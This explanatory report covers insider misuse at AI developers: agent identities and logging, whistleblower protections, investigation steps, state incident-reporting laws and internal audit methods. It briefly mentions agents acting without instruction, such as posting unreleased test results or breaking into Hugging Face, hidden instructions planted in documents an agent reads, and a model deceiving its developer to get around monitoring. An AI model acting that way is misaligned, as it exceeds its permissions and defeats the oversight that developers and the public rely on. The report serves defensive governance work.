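These methods assume that the person named in the log took the action, which may be false when an AI agent works under an employee's login. It's also possible that neither the employee nor the agent is to blame, because an outsider could have hidden instructions in a document that the agent read.

Each AI agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire when the task ends. The log should record the agent, the person who started it, and the exact instruction. If one agent starts another, the second agent's entry should also identify the first, so that investigators can trace the chain back to a person.

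Suppose an engineer's agent posts an unreleased model's test results on a public website. If the engineer told it to "tidy up the test results", the agent probably posted them without being told to. If the engineer told it to post them, the engineer used the agent as a tool. With a shared login and no record of the instruction, investigators would have only the engineer's account of what happened.

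Separate identities also make unusual behaviour easier to spot. Agents can read thousands of files in a night, so if twenty of them share an engineer's account, the engineer could copy a few hundred files by hand without changing the account's usual activity much. The copying would stand out if the agents had their own accounts.

AI agents create many more accounts to watch. If each of 5,000 employees runs ten agents, and a test flags 1% of innocent accounts, the security team gets about 550 false alarms instead of the 50 it would get from employees alone. The company can pause an agent and read its whole log with less concern for privacy than when investigating an employee, though the log may still contain things its user typed. Software can handle most of these alarms and pass on to the security team the few that involve model weights or other secrets.

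An employee might still run an agent under their own login, either to make its actions look human or to blame it later. For the most sensitive systems, the company can require a person to touch a physical security key at each login, which an agent can't do, and end the session after a few minutes. Vague instructions are harder to deal with. An engineer who tells an agent to "get whatever you need from the other team's folder" can plausibly deny almost anything, so the agent's permissions have to keep it out of that folder.

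## Reports from colleagues, investigations and notice to authorities

Colleagues often know things that no log contains, such as that an analyst is going through a bitter separation, or that a researcher who keeps copying files has been interviewing with a competitor. There are no good figures on how misuse comes to light at AI developers, but there are for ordinary fraud, which is discovered through reports from people more often than by any other method.

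### What fraud examiners have found

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about people they have investigated for defrauding their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

Tips exposed 43% of the fraud cases, internal audit 15%, and review by managers 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed at most 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their reports exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

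Frauds exposed by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips or internal audit. This may be because monitoring catches the kinds of fraud that are easy to catch early.

Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel found frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Organisations that set up a channel probably have better controls in other areas too, so the channel may not account for the full six-month difference. The figures cover only detected frauds, so 43% isn't the chance that a tip will expose any given fraud.

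### How far misuse of AI resembles fraud

The ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberately misusing an employer's resources for personal enrichment. Linwei Ding's theft from Google fits that definition. It doesn't cover an engineer who runs an unapproved model as a favour to forty colleagues, or a contractor who reads another team's folder out of curiosity.

Stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts, and an unpaid supplier will complain, but copying a weight file removes nothing that customers or suppliers would miss. Outsiders notice when misuse changes a public product, as Grok's users did twice. Automated monitoring should also work better at an AI developer than in ACFE's sample, because nearly all the work leaves digital traces.

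An AI developer therefore shouldn't expect tips to expose 43% of misuse. None of the best-known cases seems to have started with a colleague's report, although companies don't always disclose how they first learned of a problem. A colleague could have helped in Ding's case, because the former intern who scanned his badge presumably knew that Ding wasn't in the building. The intern may have thought scanning the badge was a harmless favour, which makes the case a good example for staff training.

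Whistleblowers in ACFE's cases who went to a person instead of a formal channel most often chose their direct supervisor (32%). Managers therefore need to know that they should pass on a report the same day and not question the suspect themselves.

### From a report to a decision

Suppose a colleague tells security staff that a researcher has been sending test results for an unreleased model to a private account. The colleague may be mistaken, or the researcher may have had permission.

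Investigators first preserve the logs. They stop automatic deletion for the researcher's accounts, devices and AI agents, and make a copy that nobody on the researcher's team can edit. It is best to copy widely, since they can't recover a deleted log, but open only what the inquiry needs. A common error is to ask the researcher's own team to export the files, which risks alerting the researcher.

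Investigators next decide how quickly to limit the researcher's access. Cutting it off at once may alert the researcher, who could then destroy copies at home, but leaving it in place risks further losses. If the researcher can open model weights, investigators should remove that access immediately and accept the risk of alerting them. For less valuable files, they can let a permission lapse on its normal date, or require second approvals for the whole team so that the researcher doesn't feel singled out. Investigators can go wrong by locking a laptop before copying it, or by letting someone suspected of stealing weights keep access for another week while they collect better evidence.

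Next, investigators do a lookback, searching older logs for details of the reported act, such as the private account's address, the device or the kind of file. Then they check whether anyone else has sent data to that address. The main choice is how far back to search. The usual error is to stop at the act that prompted the inquiry, as Google did at first with Ding.

Searching without a clear question is also risky, because two years of almost anyone's logs will show some broken rule. Investigators should write down what they are looking for before they start, and run the same search on a few colleagues in similar jobs. If eight out of ten also send files to private accounts, the company isn't enforcing its rule, and the researcher's behaviour is much less suspicious.

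Before the interview, investigators list possible innocent explanations and test each one against records the researcher couldn't have written. If the private account belongs to an outside evaluator, for example, there should be a contract, an entry in the approval register, or an email from a manager. A signed statement from the researcher doesn't count as independent, nor does a calendar entry the researcher could have edited. Investigators can easily end up looking only for records that confirm their suspicion, so one of them could have the job of looking for records that would clear the researcher.

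Investigators should begin the interview with open questions, such as whom the researcher shares results with and how. If they start by laying out all the evidence, a guilty person can invent a story that fits it. They still need to state the accusation before the interview ends so that an innocent person can answer it. If the researcher offers a new explanation, investigators have to check that too.

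Somebody who neither ran the investigation nor manages the researcher should make the decision. They can find that the researcher did nothing wrong, made an honest mistake, or broke a rule, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Companies tend to forget the last possibility and either dismiss the researcher or close the case. They could instead restrict the researcher's access to the most sensitive files for a while and set a date to review the case. The researcher should get the reasons for the decision in writing.

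The company also has to choose whom to tell, such as its lawyers, the board, the police or a regulator. A lawyer should be involved from the first day, because people usually put off this choice until they are certain, and a legal deadline can start long before the investigation ends.

### Leaks and protected disclosures

A leak is a disclosure of confidential information to someone the company hasn't authorised to have it. A protected disclosure is one the company can't legally punish an employee for making. Sending the same document can be either, depending on who sends it, what it shows, and who receives it.

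The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects "covered employees" who report safety concerns at frontier developers, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a term the law defines narrowly. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals either a violation of the law's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

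SB 53 protects a developer's safety researcher who sends the attorney general a test result showing a danger the law covers, but it doesn't protect sending that result to journalists or outside safety researchers. Other employees, such as a product engineer who comes across the result, have to rely on California's older and more general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

If a covered employee sues, they must show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. A careful investigation file helps an honest company do that, but a file that begins the day after the employee complained and treats ordinary behaviour as misconduct could help the employee.

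The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no protection against retaliation, though National Law Review describes a ban on it in an earlier version.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI's accusation of misconduct and the researchers' suggestion that it punished them for their safety work are both unproved.

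*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes the investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being the leaker. A week later, OpenAI fired all three at simultaneous meetings.

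The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets from it first.

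Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports Wang's account that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's mailbox for recruiting and then fired her for using it. She says she had asked the IT department to remove the access, opened a sensitive email by mistake because her phone combined the two inboxes, and told the executive immediately.

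OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in an open letter. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

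Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable. But that doesn't explain why it never told the researchers in writing, as they claim, which information they were accused of mishandling. Some of the researchers' claims should be easy to check. If Wang asked for the access to be removed nearly a year earlier, the IT department should have her request, and there should be a record of Balesni's authorisation. The Signal messages have disappeared, so neither side can use them as evidence. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them is weak evidence of guilt, though it left him without a record that might have cleared him.

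In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to specify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. Anthropic has published a rule on working with outsiders. When it gave METR staff "employee-like access", it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures. A company could also provide an approved messaging service that keeps copies of messages. An investigator could then compare what an employee sent with the excluded categories, without asking to see anyone's phone.

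Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If so, OpenAI may also hear less about misuse, since people who fear an investigation are less likely to report it.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court on 9 June 2026. He alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. By the time he sued, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had named him its president.

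Kim says he repeatedly warned that weak safeguards on Grok would lead it to discriminate and to help people make weapons of mass destruction. His allegations are mainly against his former supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, the suit alleges that Ba ignored Elon Musk's instructions on safety testing and misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European rules required. Kim was due to present his safety findings in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba called him in beforehand and told him they should part ways.

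xAI and SpaceX had not responded publicly when Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, summarised the suit, so only Kim's side of the story is known. Ba left xAI in February 2026, as Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* notes. The timing looks bad for xAI if Kim's dates are right, but a company can have decided to dismiss someone weeks before they schedule a presentation. Emails from August 2025 would probably settle that. SB 53 can't help Kim, because the governor signed it two weeks after the alleged dismissal.

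### Keeping reports away from the people they name

According to Kim, the person he complained about could also fire him. A company can reduce this risk by giving staff several places to report, including at least one outside management. For example, an outside firm could receive each report and forward it to the head of security, the general counsel or the chair of the board's audit committee, depending on who is accused. The software should automatically hide the case from anyone the report names and from everyone who works for them. This has to happen before anyone inside the company opens the report, because an accused head of security could learn within a minute who reported them.

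The details of a report often identify the reporter even when the name is left out, for example when only four people knew about a skipped test. The outside firm can hold back some details, or investigators can start with a routine check that would have found the same evidence. Anonymous reporters also need a way to answer questions, such as a numbered mailbox they can check without logging in to a company account.

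A supervisor who guesses the reporter's identity can still retaliate. The company could require that, for a year after the report, someone outside the reporter's chain of command approve any decision to dismiss or demote them. This shouldn't protect a thief who files a report as cover, because the approver can still agree to the dismissal.

Staff need to know that they are allowed to report concerns above their managers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about protecting model weights from espionage. He says, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, that human resources gave him an official warning for it. This is only his account, but a written rule that any employee may contact the board about security would have made such a warning hard to justify.

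SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, and to update the reporter every month on the investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director whom a report accuses. However, the law doesn't stop an accused executive's deputy from running the investigation. It also doesn't require developers to open the channel to anyone besides covered employees, though a sensible developer would open it to everyone, including contractors.

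### What developers must report to California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect a year later. Both laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", but their deadlines differ widely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
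|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
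| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A New York developer that has good reason to believe an incident has occurred must report it within 72 hours, including weekends. The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that telling the police within 24 hours doesn't remove this duty. The report is short and gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend it later, so they have little reason to wait for an investigation to end.

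Companies have to be able to recognise reportable incidents. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, advises them to make sure their procedures distinguish such incidents from technical bugs. It also warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws.

Most thefts of model weights wouldn't have to be reported under either law. Both laws cover unauthorised access to the weights, or changing or removing them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An employee could copy the weights of a developer's best model and sell them to a foreign government, and the developer wouldn't have to report the theft to either state under these rules unless it led to serious harm.

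Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, so a person's theft of model weights doesn't fit, even if the weights are worth more than that. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if it hurts nobody, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

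Earlier versions of New York's law would have covered more incidents. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version in which unauthorised access to weights was reportable if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The version in National Law Review also listed unauthorised use of a model, which might have covered the contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview without its biological-weapons filters. Their conduct wouldn't be reportable under the final text, because they didn't reach the weights and no injury is known.

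The California Legislature used a broader definition in the whistleblower part of SB 53, where unauthorised access to weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. This affects which employees the law protects but not what the company has to report. It probably helps security staff who guard the weights qualify as covered employees.

### What they must report about internal use

Both states also require large frontier developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, which in New York needs the office's agreement. They are confidential and cover risk assessments rather than individual acts of misuse, so a case such as an engineer putting an unapproved model on an internal server would appear only if the developer chose to include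 it.

Delaney and colleagues recommend including measures of the insider threat in these submissions, mainly for regulators to read in confidence. They also want a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That would be more useful than reporting on a fixed three-month schedule, since Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for only about six weeks before announcing it.

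Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", so it has to cover employees. If a developer's framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights and an engineer copies them alone, the developer has probably broken its framework, even if it has no incident to report. In either state, the penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

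## Auditing whether the controls work

Developers that must follow their own safety frameworks need a way to check whether they do. Internal audit can do this, and how it works is easiest to see by following a single audit from start to finish.

In the invented audit below, a developer's board wants to know whether the controls on access to unreleased models work. The procedure follows the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the profession's current rules.

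### Planning the audit

The auditors begin by finding out how access should work. They read the policies, interview the team that grants access, and watch an engineer request access to a model and a colleague approve it. They then list what could go wrong, how much harm it could do, and which control should prevent or detect it. The standards specifically require them to consider fraud, so the list must include deliberate acts as well as mistakes. For example, an administrator could grant themselves access, a contractor could keep an account after the assignment ends, or security staff could close alerts without reading them.

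Auditors rank these risks by likelihood and impact, which is partly guesswork. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative risk register for an AI developer. In the register, theft of model weights by a foreign state scores 15, while internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8, the lowest of the five risks, and has no date for any earlier assessment. The numbers are only an example, but a real company could easily give a risk a low score because nobody has examined it, then use that score as a reason not to examine it.

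The scope defines which systems, models and dates the audit covers. Here, the auditors choose every unreleased model, every way of using one, and the six months from January to June. They shouldn't just copy the company's list of systems. Anthropic's February risk report left out its human feedback platforms, so an audit that took its scope from that report would have missed the place where the biological-weapons filters were off. Auditors can use network and billing records to find systems missing from the list.

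Suppose the head of research says that one model is too secret for auditors to look at. Under the standards, this is a scope limitation. The auditors first try to resolve it with management. If they can't, the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, must take it to the board. The directors may agree to leave the project out, but they will know that nobody has tested its controls.

The auditors also need criteria for judging what they find. This company's policy requires a second person's approval before access begins, an expiry date no more than thirty days away, and a response to serious alerts within four hours, all of which an auditor can test. If the policy asked only for a "timely" response, the auditors would have to agree on a time limit with senior management or the board before they started, to avoid arguing later about whether nine hours was timely.

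Under the standards, auditors should normally tell management about an audit in advance. This is fair to busy teams, but it gives anyone with something to hide time to remove evidence. The chief audit executive sets the policy on notice, and could let auditors copy the logs first and announce the audit the next morning.

### Testing the approvals

During the six months, the company's systems recorded 10,000 access grants, each of which let one person use one unreleased model. The auditors take the records directly from the system, because a spreadsheet from the team that grants access might leave some out. They start from the grants and look for matching approvals, because starting from the approval forms would miss any access that somebody gave without one.

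The auditors draw 59 access grants at random. For each, they check that an authorised person other than the requester approved it before access began, that the reason fits the requester's job, and that access ended on time. All 59 pass.

The sample size is 59 because a clean sample of that size lets the auditors say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%. If 5% of all grants were faulty, each random draw would have a 95% chance of being sound, and the chance of drawing 59 sound ones in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A clean sample of 25 would show only that the rate is below about 11%, at the same confidence. If one of the 59 had failed, the limit would have risen to about 8%.

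Even a 5% error rate would mean 500 faulty grants out of 10,000. The table shows what larger samples achieve if the auditors find no faults. The last column assumes that exactly three of the 10,000 grants are improper.

| Grants sampled | Error rate is below about | Faulty grants there could still be | Chance of drawing any of 3 improper grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 1,100 | 0.7% |
| 59 | 5% | 500 | 1.8% |
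| 149 | 2% | 200 | 4.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 100 | 8.7% |

Even a sample of 60 has less than a 2% chance of including any of the three improper grants. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditors would need to check about 6,300 of the 10,000 grants. Sampling is a good way to test whether people usually follow a rule, but it rarely finds someone who broke it.

Software can check all 10,000 grants for missing approvals, approvals dated after access began, and people who approved their own requests. In this example, it finds three grants that an administrator's account made to itself with no approval at all. The error rate is only 0.03%, but the three grants show that administrators can bypass the rule, so the control has a design fault, however rarely anyone exploits it. The auditors pass the three grants to investigators and carry on with the audit.

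Software is much worse at judging whether a stated reason is true, so people still have to read some requests. The auditors can also pick out grants that look odd, such as those a manager approved within five seconds at 2 a.m. They have to count these separately, because they can calculate the error rate only from grants they chose at random.

### Planting violations

The auditors also stage misuse to test whether security staff would notice it, which checking approvals doesn't show. Over a month, they use test accounts to break ten rules without doing any harm. They use one account to open a folder outside its assignment, another to upload a dummy file labeled as a weight file, and a third to ask a helpful-only model for something the account's stated purpose excludes. The staff who read the alerts don't know about the tests, and they catch seven of the ten violations.

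Ten tests are too few to measure a detection rate precisely. If the staff catch seven of the ten, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 35% to 93% at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 35%, they would catch seven or more about one time in forty, and at 93% they would catch seven or fewer about as rarely. With 70 catches in 100 tests, the range would narrow to between 60% and 79%. Even ten catches out of ten would support only a rate above about 74%.

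These ranges also hold only if real misuse resembles the tests. Auditors can plant only the violations they think of, and a real thief may work harder to avoid detection, as Linwei Ding did when he disguised his files at Google. The detection rate for real misuse is therefore probably lower than in the tests.

The misses are often more useful than the percentage because they can point to a specific fault. In this example, all three are on a platform that outside vendors use, and the auditors discover that nobody had connected its alerts to the security team's system, which the company can fix within days.

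An insider caught misusing an AI system might claim the misuse was a planted test, so the chief audit executive should keep a dated list of planted tests and give a copy to the chair of the board's audit committee. Auditors should run the tests with their own test accounts and dummy files rather than tempt real employees to break the rules. Tempting employees would be unfair and would make staff less willing to talk to auditors.

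### Findings, the board and follow-up

A finding describes a gap between the criteria and what the auditors observed. Here, the policy requires a response to serious alerts within four hours, but alerts from the vendor platform reached nobody. The finding also gives the cause, the harm that could follow, a recommended fix, who must carry it out, and the deadline. Gomez and colleagues include a sample finding in which a company's normal retention rule deleted important conversations before investigators could read them. A supervisor checks that the evidence supports each finding before the report goes out.

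The head of security might still argue that vendor accounts are low risk and ask for a milder rating. Under the standards, the auditors have to discuss the disagreement and try to resolve it, but they don't have to change their results unless there is a valid reason. Both sides can explain their positions in the final report.

The directors need a short summary of the findings. For this audit, it could say that staff usually get approval before using an unreleased model, but that administrators can skip this step and one account did so three times. It could add that security staff caught seven of the ten planted violations, and that the three they missed were all on the vendor platform. The summary should also list anything the auditors couldn't test, since directors might otherwise assume it was fine.

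When management reports some months later that it has fixed the vendor platform, the auditors need to confirm this for themselves. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, advises them to get evidence that the fix is complete and that it has reduced the risk enough. A screenshot of the new alert settings would be some evidence that the fix is complete. To test whether the risk has fallen enough, the auditors can plant new violations on the platform. If security staff catch 29 out of 29, the auditors can be 95% confident that the staff catch at least 90% of such violations. The guide also recommends telling the audit committee about missed deadlines, especially those that management has repeatedly postponed.

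### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that staff at AI developers have strong incentives to overlook problems. The researchers who evaluate a model are often the ones who built it. A safety framework may also require the company to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the people who apply the framework have a motive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could attend meetings, interview staff, read documents, and hire outsiders to attack the company's security.

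Schuett also expects auditors to give directors better information. Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know from executives. The chief audit executive can tell them how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, whose members reportedly felt in 2023 that Sam Altman had withheld important information. He concedes it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything, though auditors could at least have checked which GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved.

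Schuett's suggestion that auditors act as a contact point for whistleblowers is less convincing. Auditors have some advantages in this role, because they don't answer to management and can handle secret material without sending it outside the company. But auditors who receive the reports can't give the board an independent opinion on how well the company handles them. It would be better for someone else to run the reporting channel and for the auditors to test it.

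Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has disadvantages. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks internal auditors could have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Senior researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and management can influence them informally. The results also depend heavily on whom the company hires, and few people have experience of both AI and internal audit. There are also no established methods for auditing frontier AI yet. He still thinks the benefits outweigh these problems.

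The skills shortage is probably less serious for audits of staff misuse than for audits of the models themselves, because checking approvals, expiry dates and alerts is fairly ordinary IT audit work. When auditors need an AI specialist, the Institute of Internal Auditors allows the chief audit executive to borrow one from elsewhere in the company as a "guest auditor". The guest shouldn't audit their own team.

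Evidence for the benefits is limited. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but companies that take controls seriously may also be more likely to set up a good audit team. The fraud examiners' survey suggests that a developer would still need monitoring and tips to find most misuse. Schuett's strongest argument is that auditors can find broken controls, as they did on the vendor platform in the invented audit.

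### What to audit and how often

Schuett left open how a developer should set up internal audit in practice. Gomez and colleagues, working for the research organisation Arcadia Impact, compare the main options. They group possible audits by whether the audit examines the model's behaviour, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions.

For misuse by staff, it matters most to audit the systems around the model, including access controls, logs, monitoring and the security of model weights. An audit of the model itself might show that it refuses dangerous requests, but those refusals offer little protection against theft or the misuse of a helpful-only version. Results from system audits also stay useful longer, because companies change their logging less often than people discover new ways to trick a model.

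Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, since they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can be misleading on their own. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch a known flaw, which attackers then exploited. Decision-making still needs auditing, because someone with the authority to approve a model can do so without proper scrutiny. As one test, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for decisions that the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed. If auditors find none in two years, people probably aren't taking the framework seriously, though it's possible that every proposal was safe.

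Companies typically audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. Full quarterly audits would give more current results, but the audited teams would spend much of their time finding documents and answering questions. Gomez and colleagues recommend quarterly audits only for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, but even those could be too slow for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced within weeks of first using it.

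In continuous auditing, software repeats a test automatically. For example, it could check every night that each new access grant has an approval, which would have revealed each of the administrator's three grants within a day. Staff also don't have to keep sending records to the auditors. But the software takes money and engineering skill to build and maintain, it may collect a lot of sensitive data in one place, and somebody has to check that it works.

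Continuous auditing can also compromise the auditors' independence if security staff come to rely on the nightly results to find improper access. A sensible solution is for the auditors to hand a useful test over to the security team once it works, and then audit whether the team runs it and acts on the results.

A developer could combine these approaches by checking approvals every night, planting ten violations a month, and doing a full audit once a year. If staff caught 84 of the 120 violations planted over a year, and their performance stayed fairly constant, the true detection rate would probably be between about 61% and 78%.

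### How much auditors may see

Auditors need to see more than policies to tell whether anyone follows them, but an auditor who can see everything is another insider who could steal it. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might want into four kinds, according to what it can show.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is responsible for what |
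| Procedural | Procedures, system documentation | Whether controls look adequate on paper |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | System logs, test results, model weights | Whether automated controls work |

The paper recommends that most auditors see only policies and similar documents, and that a few technical specialists examine sensitive material in a clean room. A clean room is a closed computer environment that has no outside network, portable drives or screen capture and logs everything the specialist does. The company can also limit how long a specialist has access and how many requests they make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

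Auditors checking staff access rarely need to open the weights. They can compare fingerprints to confirm that the approved model is running, and use logs for most other checks. To protect employees' privacy, they should read prompts only from the sessions in their sample, with names hidden where possible.

If the company refuses to share evidence that the auditors need, the auditors should give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. For example, if they could read the alert policy but not the alerts, they can say that the policy is sound, but not that anyone responds to alerts within four hours.

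### An internal head with outside specialists

Gomez and colleagues also compare ways to staff internal audit. An in-house team knows the company and can keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt its independence. Auditors who come from a safety team may also have to test controls they designed. An outside firm can start quickly and has experience of other companies, but the developer has to share more secrets with it, and the firm may be lenient with a client that also buys its consulting services.

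They prefer to have an employee head internal audit and bring in outside specialists for particular jobs. The invented audit supports this fairly well. It helped to have an insider who could find out about the vendor platform, arrange the planted violations quietly, and return months later to check the fix. Outside specialists might have been better at devising the violations, because they are less likely to share the staff's assumptions about which attacks are possible.

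The preference is harder to defend on grounds of independence. Gomez and colleagues consider the mixed arrangement strong on this point if the company governs it properly, partly because outside experts take part in the most important audits. But those experts can't add much independence if the head of audit picks them, renews their contracts and decides what they see. One of the paper's examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly.

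Relying on a company's answers is a poor way to look for insider misuse, because the people who answer may not know about the misuse or may be hiding it. At least one outside specialist should therefore examine the raw logs, in a clean room if necessary. The audit committee should approve the choice of specialists and speak to them without management or the head of audit present.

With those changes, the mixed arrangement seems the best choice for a large developer, but this is a judgement. Gomez and colleagues have no data comparing the three arrangements at AI developers and say the question needs more research. A smaller company could start with an outside firm and bring the work in-house as it grows. The paper describes Monzo, a British online bank, doing this between 2018 and 2024.

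### What a security certificate shows

Developers often point customers to security credentials such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the controls a company has described for a particular system. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security.

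A clean Type II report is useful evidence because an outsider has tested the company's records and found, for example, that managers removed former employees' accounts on time. But the company chooses which system the report covers. If it chose the service that customers pay for, the report may not cover the research machines where staff use helpful-only models.

The firm also tests the controls the company has described, which is different from testing whether a determined engineer could get around them. xAI's complaint against Xuechen Li illustrates the difference because it lists both SOC 2 Type II compliance and the alleged copying.

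Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers cover company-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. The checks also mostly did not cover internal use of models before release. Anyone who relies on a SOC 2 report to judge the risk from insiders should therefore check which systems and dates it covers and which exceptions the auditor found.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

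The European Commission describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Under commitment 8, signatories must assign responsibility for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets each company decide who does the assessment and how to organise it.

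A developer could therefore probably meet the commitment by hiring an outside firm. However, adhering to the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The code is more demanding about whom to guard against. The glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines insider threats to include hostile acts by senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI systems, as well as accidental leaks of a model. Auditors who used that definition would have to test whether the controls also constrain senior managers.

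### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

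The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The law doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

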